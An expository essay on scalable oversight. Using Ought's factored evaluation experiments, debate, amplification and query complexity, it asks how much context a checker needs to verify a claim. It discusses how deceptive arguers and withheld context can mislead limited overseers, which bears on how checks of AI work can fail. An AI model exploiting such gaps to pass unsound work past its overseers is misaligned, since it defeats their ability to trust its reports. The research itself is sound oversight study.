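# Whether checking the result of a subtask needs less context than producing it

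## Background: tasks split among workers who each see only a part

Factored cognition is the division of a large piece of thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, so that each worker needs to see little beyond their own. The non-profit research organisation Ought made it its main project in 2018. Ought wanted to know whether people who each work for a few minutes, without seeing the whole task, can together do work that none of them could do alone. It was interested in this as a way to train AI, because if people can break good thinking into short, explicit steps, a machine learning system can imitate those steps.

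Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's introductory page, starts with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question, but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have fifteen minutes each. Each copy also has 100 assistants of its own, which makes 10,000 at the second level, and so on. Which questions could still not be answered?

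Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, described the working version in a talk also called *Factored Cognition* (2018). Each worker gets a workspace with one question and a scratchpad, and can ask subquestions, which go to other workers. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces. A question about something large, such as a book, includes a pointer that the worker can open piece by piece. In principle a tree of these workspaces can run any algorithm, so if it fails on a problem, it is because people could not compose the right procedure out of short tasks. Stuhlmüller's hard case was an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A worker with fifteen minutes lacks the concepts that an ordinary reader would have built up over weeks of easier exercises.

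### Producers, checkers and what they can read

Suppose a city council receives a 300-page inspection report on a bridge and wants to know whether the inspectors recommend closing it to lorries. One person reads the whole report and answers yes. A second person receives only that answer and one quotation, "Heavy vehicles should not use the bridge," and must decide whether to accept the answer.

The first person is the producer and the second is the checker. A worker's context is everything that worker can read while working, including instructions, source material, earlier steps and the purpose of the whole task. The rest of the report, which the producer could read but the checker cannot, is withheld context. Most of it would not change the checker's verdict. But if page 212 limits the restriction to three weeks of repairs, and the council was asking about a permanent closure, a checker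 who saw that page would reject the answer, so the page is verdict-changing context.

Factored generation would have split up the work of producing the answer. Thirty people might each read ten pages, and another person might combine their notes. Factored evaluation splits only the judging, so the producer can work in any way. One checker decides whether the quotation supports the claim, another decides whether the claim answers the council's question, and a fixed rule combines their verdicts.

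### Experiments in factored generation

Ought began by having people produce answers. Ought (2018) described seven one-hour online sessions in which groups of seven to ten people worked almost entirely on reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, mostly with 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up this way, and the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought that more time and practice would have fixed this, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also concluded that the time limit had made people frantic, and that limiting how many characters each workspace could take in and send out would be a better way to enforce the split.

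A parallel series of experiments had people work in relay instead of in a tree. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report on 103 volunteer programmers who worked on puzzles from the website Project Euler, which require some mathematical insight and some code. Each volunteer had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before handing both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, started 40 puzzles and solved four.

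The relay failures have as much to do with checking work as with producing it. The longest chain ran to 41 players and ended without a solution, probably because one wrong line of code was still there when the last player took over. Project Euler immediately accepts or rejects a final number, but a rejection does not show where the error is, and the program had grown too large for a newcomer to search in ten minutes. In comments on the write-up, a participant recalled ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. Players made progress more easily when someone had left a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was seldom self-contained, because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

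The figure of four out of 40 does not support much more than this, because most players were new to the format, some could not have solved these puzzles alone either, and nobody ran a controlled comparison with solo work.

Language models later allowed a cleaner comparison. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested an Anthropic model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). With ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in a single context before answering. With factored decomposition, it first writes subquestions, answers each in a fresh context that does not contain the original question, and then uses those answers to choose a final one. For example, to decide whether Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch, the model is asked in one context only how big a Great Dane is. The study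 also tested an intermediate method, in which the model writes subquestions and answers them all in one context.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Change in accuracy when the prompt contains a misleading cue (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0 | −11.3 |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6 | −16.0 |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8 | −3.6 |

Comparison with the intermediate method shows that most of the loss came from separating the contexts, which lowered the score by nearly four points, while writing subquestions barely lowered it. The separation therefore withheld useful information, but it also protected the model from misleading cues, such as a user's hint at a wrong answer, because the worker on a subquestion never saw them. It also improved the other measures of faithfulness, which is how closely the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. When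 the researchers planted errors in the reasoning or cut it short, the final answer changed more than it did under chain of thought, which suggests that the model was using what it had written.

That loss of accuracy was found in one model from 2023 and is not a general rule. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model examine a long prompt through code and call itself on snippets of it. On four long-context tasks, this did much better than having the model read the prompt directly, even when the prompt was short enough to fit. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split its task further, into minimal subtasks with a vote on each, and completed more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. With an error rate of one per cent per step, such a run would be expected to fail after about a hundred steps.

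Towers of Hanoi, however, is easy to split among workers. The position of the disks and a fixed rule determine the next move, so a worker doesn't need to know the previous 900,000 moves. Long documents are harder to split. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) found that models without special training generally made poor use of a system for dividing a document among subagents (further copies of a model, each with its own context), and did better when given the whole document. They needed training to learn how to split the work. Part of the difficulty is that somebody must decide what each worker needs. As *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out, a subagent does not see the main agent's context, so the main agent has to pass on enough of it and often repeats the same material to several workers.

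### From generation to evaluation

Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation in March 2019, before any of these results with language models. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the change with the toy task of listing all the nouns in a sentence. In factored generation a participant has to produce the list, whereas in factored evaluation the participant sees two proposed answers and picks the better one.

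Ought had several reasons to focus on evaluating answers rather than producing them. If experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, there is no point in recreating that ability from tiny steps. The trees of subtasks needed to generate an answer to any interesting question had also turned out to be enormous. For training AI, a demonstration shows a learner what good work looks like, but an evaluation can score work that differs from the demonstration. Evaluation is often easier than production. For example, checking a completed Sudoku takes far less work than solving it.

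The new experiments were also motivated by the hope that a checker, who does not have to find the answer, might not have to read everything the producer read. Ought tested this directly. A judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the full review. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, one honestly and the other under instructions to deceive. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which a new judge chose between two new answers. Neither expert could misquote the review.

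In the 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, Stuhlmüller used the example of a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. The question is whether the plan could have worked. To a judge who has not read the article, "no, the approach had fundamental problems" and "yes, if commanders had not opposed it" look equally plausible. The judge asks for the best argument and learns that a television programme once built a boat from the material. Further questions narrow the dispute to whether the programme's makers thought the method would work at full scale. By then each side has only a quotation to offer, and one of them plainly answers the question.

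By October 2019, Ought's trials with participants had not shown that the method worked reliably. Participants did not discover good questioning strategies by playing, and one tree had still not reached a verdict after more than two months, 42 subquestions, and 195 assignments to 22 people. Ought then moved to simpler, fixed arguments, including claims about film reviews that people judged one step at a time (Ought 2020).

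### Why overseers of AI want checks that need little context

The usual way to train an AI system on a task without an automatic score is to have people demonstrate the task or rate the results. Neither method works for some tasks. Stuhlmüller gave the example of advice on which causes to support. The outcomes may take ten years to appear and are hard to interpret even then, so the person who asked has to judge the reasoning behind the advice instead. But people delegate because the expert knows more than they could take in, so they can't follow the full reasoning either.

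Two proposals from 2018 try to get around this, and both rely on a human who reads only fragments. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a human expert answers a hard question by putting subquestions to several copies of the current AI model and combining their replies. The model then trains to reproduce the combined answers, and copies of the improved model help the expert answer harder questions in the next round. To answer a question about the risks in a hundred-page design document, the expert would look at small parts as needed and split the question until each piece depended on isolated facts. The authors wrote that "hopefully" this can be done. They acknowledged that their experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up real tasks, because the experiments used five algorithmic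 puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and replaced the human with a hand-written program.

The other proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) also proposes using it for questions about material too large for the human to examine, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky. The debaters would reveal the small regions that matter.

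### Less effort, less skill, less context

"Checking is easier than producing" can mean that checking takes less effort, less skill or less context. People who discuss oversight often switch between these meanings, although evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

Checking a Sudoku solution takes less effort than finding it because the checker doesn't have to search. But the checker still reads as much as the solver did, including the printed clues. Without the clues, a checker would accept any grid that obeys the rules, even the solution to a different puzzle.

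Irving and colleagues illustrate a difference in skill with an amateur Go player who watches two professionals play. The amateur can't evaluate their moves but can judge from the final score which of them is probably better. The amateur is much weaker than the players but sees the whole board throughout the game.

The judge of the album review lacks only context. An ordinary reader can understand a Pitchfork review, and anyone allowed to read this one could have answered the question in minutes. Ought imposed the reading limit as a convenient stand-in for the gap between a layperson and an expert, though lacking part of a text may affect a judge differently from lacking expertise. The experiment also shows that reducing how much each judge reads can increase the labour and skill required. In the tree with 195 assignments, no judge had to read much, but the process took an enormous amount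 of labour, and the judges needed considerable skill to think of useful questions.

The standard theoretical argument that checking is easy concerns effort. Irving and colleagues compare human judgement with the complexity class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. In that definition, the verifier has limited running time but receives the entire problem along with the proposed solution. For the picture of the sky, they therefore had to add a rule that debaters may reveal pieces, provided the pieces are genuine.

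## Which claims a small piece of evidence can settle

The definition of NP limits a verifier's time. Query complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, instead counts how much of the input an algorithm reads and ignores how much it calculates. It therefore gives an exact way to compare the context needed to find an answer with the context needed to confirm one.

### Finding an answer and confirming it

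*Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2002) surveys the usual setting, a yes-or-no question about a string of n bits. For a document, each bit can stand for a page, with 1 if the page contains a particular statement X and 0 if it doesn't. A rule f turns the whole string into an answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no. An algorithm reads one bit at a time and can choose the next based on what it has read so far. Its possible paths form a tree, so the number of bits that the best algorithm has to read on the worst input is called the decision-tree complexity of f, written D(f).

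A certificate is a part of the input that is enough to prove that an answer is right. Formally, for a yes-or-no function f, it is a set of positions and their contents such that f gives the same answer for every input that matches them. C₁(f) is the number of positions needed, in the worst case, to prove a yes answer, and C₀(f) is the same for a no answer. The certificate complexity C(f) is the larger of the two.

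A set of pages is a certificate if nothing that could be written on the pages withheld from the checker would change the verdict. This is stricter than requiring the right verdict, because a checker who accepts a correct claim based on one quotation may have been lucky that no other page contradicted it.

The producer finds the certificate. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (Kayal, Laplante and colleagues, 2026) describes the checker's part as a separate task. The checker knows one complete input z, and must accept the real input if it is identical to z and reject it if the function's answer on it differs from the answer on z. The producer announces what is on every page, and the checker opens enough pages to be sure that the answer is right. If the announcement is wrong about a page that makes no difference to the answer, the checker doesn't have to notice.

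Confirming an answer never takes more reading than finding it, because the pages an algorithm reads before it stops are a certificate for the answer. How much less reading it takes depends on the function f.

### Four claims about 1,000 pages

The table gives the worst-case number of pages for four claims about a document of 1,000 pages.

| Claim | To find out whether it is true | To confirm it when true | To refute it when false |
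|---|---|---|---|
| Some page says X | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| No page says X | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Most pages say X | 1,000 | 501 | 500 |
| The number of pages saying X is even | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Someone looking for X may find it on the first page they open, or only on the last. If the first 999 pages split 500 to 499, the last page determines whether there is a majority. For every claim in the table, finding out whether it is true can therefore require reading all 1,000 pages.

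The certificates differ greatly in size. One page is enough to prove that some page says X. To prove that no page does, a checker needs all 1,000, because any unopened page could be the exception. Proving that a majority say X takes 501 pages that do, and ruling a majority out takes 500 that don't. Settling whether the number of pages that say X is even takes all 1,000, because any unread page could change the answer. These cases follow from a general rule in the lecture notes *Boolean Function Complexity Measures* (Kopparty, Cai and Langley, 2020): if changing one position would change the answer, every certificate for that input has to include that position.

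All four claims concern the same pages, and deciding whether a page says X takes the same skill each time, so only the form of the claim determines whether a checker can skip 999 pages or none. A lawyer can prove that a contract contains a penalty clause by pointing to the clause, but no extract can prove that the contract has no such clause. Many of the assurances people want about AI systems' work are negative claims like this, for example that a program has no security hole or that a summary leaves out nothing important.

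Buhrman and de Wolf consider algorithms that choose which pages to read at random and may be wrong up to a third of the time. For any claim that depends only on how many pages say X, this reduces the number of pages read in the worst case by at most a constant factor. With 1,000 pages, their bounds imply that such an algorithm must still read at least 167 pages for the majority claim and 334 for each of the others.

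A majority claim is hardest to check by sampling when the pages are almost evenly split. If 700 of 1,000 pages contain X, a random sample of 50 will show a majority more than 99 times in 100. The claim that no page contains X is hardest to check when there is a single exception, which is harder to dismiss as unlikely than a near tie. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule against a list of J requirements. If the schedule breaks only one, checking one requirement at random finds the fault with probability 1/J. Likewise, a checker who reads 100 random pages out of 1,000 has a 10 per cent chance of finding the one page that contains X, and needs to read 950 for a 95 per cent chance.

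The figures in the table also assume that any combination of pages is possible. A checker who knows more about the document may need less of it. If the checker knows that X appears on at least half the pages or on none, ten random pages without it leave a chance of less than one in 1,000 that the document contains it. If the checker has good reason to trust that an index is complete, one page of the index may settle a negative claim about the whole book.

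### When both answers have short certificates

"Some page says X" has a very short certificate when it is true and a very long one when it is false. It would be more useful to have claims with short certificates either way, because then a checker would need little context whatever the answer turned out to be. There is a limit to how much this can save:

D(f) ≤ C₀(f) · C₁(f)

A certificate for yes and a certificate for no can't both fit the same document, because its answer would then be both yes and no. If the two had no page in common, or matched on every page they shared, some document would fit both. So every certificate for yes must differ from every certificate for no on at least one page that both include.

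Kopparty and colleagues use this overlap to find the answer. The reader knows f but hasn't seen the document. They choose any certificate for no that fits what they have read so far, and read its remaining pages, of which there are at most C₀(f). If the contents match, the answer is no. If they don't, the reader chooses another certificate for no that still fits and repeats the process. If none fits, the answer is yes.

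In each round, the reader also reads at least one new page of every certificate for yes that still fits the document. Such a certificate disagrees with the chosen certificate for no about some page, and the reader can't have seen that page before the round, because both certificates fitted everything read up to then. A certificate for yes has at most C₁(f) pages, so after C₁(f) rounds the reader has either read one completely, which proves that the answer is yes, or ruled them all out. The reader therefore needs at most C₁(f) rounds of at most C₀(f) pages each.

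Suppose ten pages are always enough to prove the answer, whether it is yes or no. Then nobody needs to read more than 100 pages to find the answer, even in a document of a million pages, so handing the search to a producer saves the checker at most 90 pages of reading. The lecture notes compare this result to the statement P = NP ∩ co-NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose yes and no answers both have quickly checkable proofs.

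The inequality also limits how short certificates can be. If finding the answer can take all n pages, the product of C₀(f) and C₁(f) is at least n, so the larger of the two is at least the square root of n. That is 32 pages for a 1,000-page document and 100 pages for a 10,000-page one. This minimum may not hold if the checker knows that certain combinations of pages never occur, because the proof relies on a document containing both certificates, and that document may be one that never occurs.

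### A claim with two layers

Some claims can be settled with the minimum amount of evidence. One example is the claim that every chapter of a book contains a page saying X, where the book has 100 chapters of 100 pages each. One such page from each chapter proves the claim, and one full chapter without such a page disproves it, so 100 pages are enough either way. Deciding the claim without knowing which pages to read can take all 10,000. Buhrman and de Wolf use the same structure as an example, and Kayal and colleagues, who call it Tribes, use it to show how deciding a claim differs from certifying it.

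One example is the claim that every chapter of a book has a page containing statement X, where the book has 100 chapters of 100 pages each. If the claim is true, the producer can prove it with one such page from each chapter, or 100 pages in all. If it is false, the producer can disprove it with all 100 pages of a chapter that lacks the statement. Either way, the checker reads one per cent of the book.

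Finding out whether the claim is true may take reading all 10,000 pages. In the worst case, whatever order the reader opens the pages in, each chapter they finish says X only on the last page they read in it. When one page of the book is left, the answer still depends on that page. If it says X, the claim is true. If it doesn't, its chapter has no page that says X, and the claim is false. This matches the inequality exactly, since 100 times 100 is 10,000.

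The certificate is also easy to divide among checkers. If the claim is true, 100 people can each read one page and report whether it says X, and a fixed rule combines their reports. In a debate, a judge may need to read only one page, because the opponent has to name a chapter that supposedly lacks X and the producer can answer with a page from it.

But people make mistakes, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out that every additional check protects against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If each of the 100 readers independently has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly failing a good page, and one failure is enough to reject the claim, a true claim survives only about 37 per cent of the time. Query complexity leaves out this risk because its algorithms read every position correctly.

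Random choice can help the producer more with layered claims than with the four flat ones. Buhrman and de Wolf describe a claim built from alternating layers of "and" and "or", each of which joins two smaller claims. With 20 layers, there are about a million pages at the bottom. An algorithm that makes no random choices may have to read them all. One that picks a branch at random, and skips the other if the first settles the result, reads only about n^0.754 pages on average, or roughly 35,000. A certificate takes 1,024 pages, so the checker still reads far fewer, but the producer can now avoid most of the reading too.

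### Less effort with no less context

Matrix multiplication shows how widely effort and context can diverge. A matrix here is a table of numbers with n rows and n columns. Each entry of the product of A and B is found by multiplying the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adding the results. Doing this separately for all n² entries takes about n³ multiplications, or a billion for matrices with 1,000 rows.

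Suppose a producer claims that an n × n matrix C is the product AB. A checker can test this much faster than by multiplying A and B again. The checker makes a random list r of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only about n² operations, so for 1,000 rows the test takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) dates the method to a 1977 paper by Freivalds and credits it with opening up the study of certifying algorithms, which supply an easily checked proof along with each answer.

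A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes at most half the time. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent*, gives a small example. A and B are both the two-by-two identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their product is also the identity. The producer instead claims a product with rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying either the correct product or the claimed one by the list (1, 1) gives (1, 1), because the two errors in the claimed top row cancel out. With the list (1, 0), the correct product gives (1, 0) and the claimed one gives (0, 0), which exposes the error.

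For any wrong entry, changing the position in r that multiplies it from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so at most one of these values can make the two sides equal. A wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 independent tests.

The checker does far less arithmetic than the producer but reads more. The producer needs the 2n² numbers in A and B, while the test uses all 3n² numbers in A, B and C. No certificate for a correct product can be much smaller. Unless A has a column of zeros or B has a row of zeros, changing any single number in the three matrices would make the claim false, so a certificate has to include every number. A randomised test can't safely skip a large share of them either. If it ignored a random half of the entries in C, it would miss a single wrong entry at least half the time, however often the checker repeated the arithmetic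 on the other half.

How much work Freivalds' test saves depends on how fast matrices can be multiplied. Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had reduced it to about 2.371 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, which would mean that multiplying takes hardly more operations than Freivalds' test. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. With that exponent, and ignoring constant factors, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows takes a billion operations (n^(9/4)) and checking the result takes 100 million (n²), a tenth of the work. The advantage grows with n.

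That saving depends on using random choices and tolerating a small chance of error. Chen proved that a checker that makes no random choices and must be right on every input needs about as many operations as multiplication does. The two tasks have the same exponent, whatever its value, so OpenAI's result makes the exponent 9/4 for this kind of checking too. A certificate for a correct product still includes practically every number.

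The claim that C equals AB means that no entry of C is wrong, so one counterexample refutes it, as with "no page says X". Once somebody points out a wrong entry, a checker can recompute it from one row of A and one column of B. If the matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, the checker reads 2,001 numbers, including the disputed entry, out of three million.

Without that pointer, the same check will almost never find a single error, because a random entry has a one-in-a-million chance of being the wrong one. It works better when there are many errors. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (Künnemann, 2018) checks random entries in this way for products with at least about n wrong entries. If 1,000 of the million entries are wrong, 3,000 random checks will find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. Each check could go to a different person, who would need only 2,001 numbers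 as context, but together these people would read about 95 per cent of the rows of A and the columns of B.

### Knowing the rule and reading each page alone

All of these counts assume that the checker knows the rule f. In Kayal and colleagues' certification task, f is fixed and only the input is in doubt. Knowing f adds nothing to the count, however complicated f is. Someone who checks part of a larger task may not know the rule, because it depends on what the answer is for.

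Suppose the sentence about heavy vehicles in the bridge report is on page 140. If the council wants to know whether the inspectors recommend any restriction on lorries, page 140 is enough to prove that they do. If it wants to know whether they recommend a permanent closure, the answer is yes only if some page recommends keeping lorries off the bridge and no page limits that advice to a certain period. Proving a yes therefore takes all 300 pages, while page 212, which contains a three-week limit, is enough to prove a no. A checker who receives the quotation without the council's question cannot tell which of these rules to apply.

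The model also assumes that a checker can tell whether a page counts as 0 or 1 by reading that page alone. Real pages depend on one another, and a quotation can mean something different out of context. If page 3 of the bridge report defines heavy vehicles as those over 40 tonnes, the sentence on page 140 doesn't apply to a 20-tonne lorry. The checker then needs both pages, but may find nothing on page 140 that shows this.

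## Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's last experiment on factored evaluation, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), used film reviews published under the name of the American critic Roger Ebert. Film reviews contain many sentences that mean something different out of context, so they are a demanding test for checkers who read only quotations. In the earlier game about album reviews, judges had to invent their own questions, and few were good at it. Among the strategies Ought collected from that game was one from its researcher William Saunders. Experts would first write out a complete argument in a standard format, so judges would only have to decide whether each step held.

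### How the experiment worked

The "experts" were Ought employees who had read the whole review. For each review, one expert wrote a root claim that they thought was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The same expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, by building a claim tree, in which subclaims support the root claim and quotations from the review support the subclaims. A second expert attacked the tree with rebuttal quotations but could not add any explanation. The rebuttals might show that the review did not support a claim, or that a supporting quotation was out of context.

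Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, the judge saw only the root claim. At depth 1, the judge also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttals, whereas a whole review might run to 5,000 characters. At depth 2, there were subclaims between the root claim and the quotations, which split the argument into 4.2 steps on average. For example, a tree with three subclaims has one step from the quotations to each subclaim and a fourth from the subclaims to the root claim.

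A judge read only one step, then estimated the probability, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the claim was true. Judges of the top step had to assume that the subclaims were true, since other people were checking those. In debate, by contrast, the judge usually reads the whole exchange.

At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a chosen percentile. For example, if four judges answer 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent and the 50th is 25 per cent. The step passed if the combined figure exceeded a chosen threshold. A tree passed only if every step did, so one rejected step was enough to reject the root claim.

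Of the 51 trees, 49 had enough judgments for the main analysis. The root claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on the 49 trees, including 1,552 on the 207 steps at depth 2. The depth-2 judgments alone average about 32 per root claim, and each root claim is about a text that one person could read in a few minutes.

### Better than guessing, at some settings

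Judges who saw only the root claim did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. Any success at the other depths therefore had to come from the arguments.

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. It measured this by precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. Recall is the share of true claims that the judges accept, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. For each depth, Ought looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80 per cent.

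| Depth | Percentile | Threshold (%) | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, 10 of the 11 accepted claims were true. Eleven trees picked at random would include that many true claims less than twice in 1,000 tries. But Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, which can make precision look much better than it is. At depth 0, for example, judges who were guessing reached perfect precision because the chosen settings accepted only two claims and both happened to be true.

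Other settings did much worse. At depth 2, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50 per cent gave a precision of about 0.6 and an accuracy just under 0.6. The median judgment with a threshold of 75 per cent gave an accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim. Ought had set a threshold in advance based on earlier work, but found that the new set-up differed too much from that work for the threshold to be useful.

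Precision also depends on the share of claims that are true, which was about half in this experiment. If only one claim in ten were true, and judges accepted true and false claims at the same rates as before, precision would drop from 0.91 to about 0.54.

The experiment could not show whether splitting the argument further helped. Judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim at depth 2 than at depth 1, a difference too small to mean much. Judges of the top step at depth 2 could read up to 400 characters of subclaims as well as the rebuttals, so some had more context than any judge at depth 1.

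The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and most steps had an average estimate above 50 per cent, even when the claim was false. This helps to explain why the best percentile at depth 2 was the 1st. With an average of 7.5 judgments per step, the 1st percentile is close to the lowest estimate, so a single sceptical judge could make a step fail, and the whole tree with it. A step with more judges was therefore more likely to fail, and Ought did not keep the number of judges per step constant.

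Ought's staff wrote the claims and the arguments, and were told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. This kept the steps from text to claim short, and the judges might have done worse on claims from an independent source. Some people judged several steps of the same tree. Ought asked them whether they had learned anything from the other steps, and excluded their judgments if they had.

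### Quotations that the full review reverses

Ought examined the mistakes at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, where the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Many of the false claims followed a pattern that shows what withheld context can do. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review, then

P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Someone who reads only the quotation should think the claim more likely true than false, but reading the whole review should make them almost sure it is false. A judge who sees only the quotation can therefore reason well about the step and still reach the wrong verdict.

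One such claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats." "Kids" and "brats" could mean teenagers, but the reviewer used them for immature people in their twenties. Several remarks in the review point to this, including a mention that one member of the group is a college graduate. Ought found it hard to condense these remarks into a short rebuttal.

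A short rebuttal can fail even when the review as a whole is decisive. A probability of 0.6 is odds of three to two in favour of the claim, and 0.1 is odds of one to nine, so the rest of the review has to shift the odds by a factor of 13.5 to lower the probability from 0.6 to 0.1. Suppose it consists of ten independent remarks, each 1.3 times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. Together they shift the odds by a factor of nearly 14, which is enough. But a judge who sees only one of them goes from 60 per cent to about 54, and still accepts the claim.

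Sometimes the limit was only slightly too tight, and the context that would have changed the verdict would have fit in a quotation of 300 characters but not in one of 200. In other cases, that context was spread throughout the review. Irony and figurative language caused some of the trouble, because the literal reading was more plausible until the judge knew how the reviewer was writing.

Text elsewhere could still overturn the claim, so the supporting quotation was not a certificate in the query complexity sense. The judge could not tell this from the step alone, because the quotation about rich kids reads the same whether the next paragraph describes a school or a graduation party.

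### Missing evidence and scattered evidence

Ought found that ambiguous or figurative quotations contributed to only three of the nine false acceptances. Judges' failure to notice that key evidence was missing contributed to eight, and individual steps that were too complex also contributed to eight.

One false root claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. None of these subclaims shows that the political statement was what the reviewer was glad to see spread, though together they seem to support the root claim. The reviewer was glad to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread.

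A judge could have noticed much of this flaw without reading the review, by comparing the subclaims with the exact wording of the root claim. Missing it was therefore partly a failure of skill or attention, and more context might not have helped. But a judge who noticed it would still not have known whether the review contained the missing evidence and the expert had left it out.

The rebutting expert had read the review but could not point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations and no quotation can prove that something is absent.

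For six of the 12 rejected true claims, the problem was instead that the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, which made it hard to build a convincing small tree. One review described a character called Ruth who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose pickup truck spews smoke, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole conveys that the film is good, but no single sentence does. Similarly, a reviewer can spend two paragraphs on the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word.

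As with the claims about a majority of pages, the verdict here depends on a total. More subclaims may help if each can cover part of that total. But if the impression depends on the combined effect of the sentences, the subclaims have to describe that effect, and a judge who sees only one quotation cannot tell whether the description is fair.

Some wrong rejections were not due to context. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees, such as making a subclaim more specific than necessary, contributed substantially to eight of the 12. Five of the root claims were debatable even for someone who had read the review.

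### What it costs to reject a tree for one step

Under the weakest-link rule, an overly specific subclaim makes the whole tree fail, even though the root claim might hold without it. A rule that tolerated a few failed subclaims could still accept the tree.

The rule can also reject a flawless argument. Suppose each sound step passes 90 per cent of the time, and judges' mistakes on different steps are independent. The probabilities then multiply. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical study of combining unreliable checks, shows this for a result that several verifiers must all accept. A sound tree therefore passes about 66 per cent of the time if it has four steps (0.9⁴), and about 0.5 per cent of the time if it has 50 (0.9⁵⁰). Ought hoped eventually to use trees of depth 5. If every claim in such a tree has three subclaims, there are 121 steps, and a sound tree passes about three times in a million.

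Longer trees also lead to more false claims being rejected, but they do not make it easier to tell true claims from false ones. Suppose a sound step passes 90 per cent of the time and an unsound step passes 30 per cent of the time. A false tree with one unsound step then passes about 22 per cent of the time if it has four steps and 0.17 per cent if it has 50. In both cases a true tree of the same length is three times as likely to pass, so adding sound steps only reduces the number of acceptances.

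Adding judges to each step can help. If five people judge each step independently and the majority decides, a sound step passes about 99 per cent of the time instead of 90. A sound tree with 50 steps then passes about 65 per cent of the time, and the false tree about 11 per cent. This method takes 250 judgments, which is a lot of labour, but it is far better than one that accepts almost nothing.

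Voting does not help when the judges all lack the same context. If the quotation about rich kids misleads 70 per cent of judges, a majority of five will accept the step about 84 per cent of the time, and a larger panel will accept it even more often. *Odds Law* states that, in general, majority voting can make a verdict as reliable as desired if each vote is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, but below 50 per cent, more votes make the right verdict less likely.

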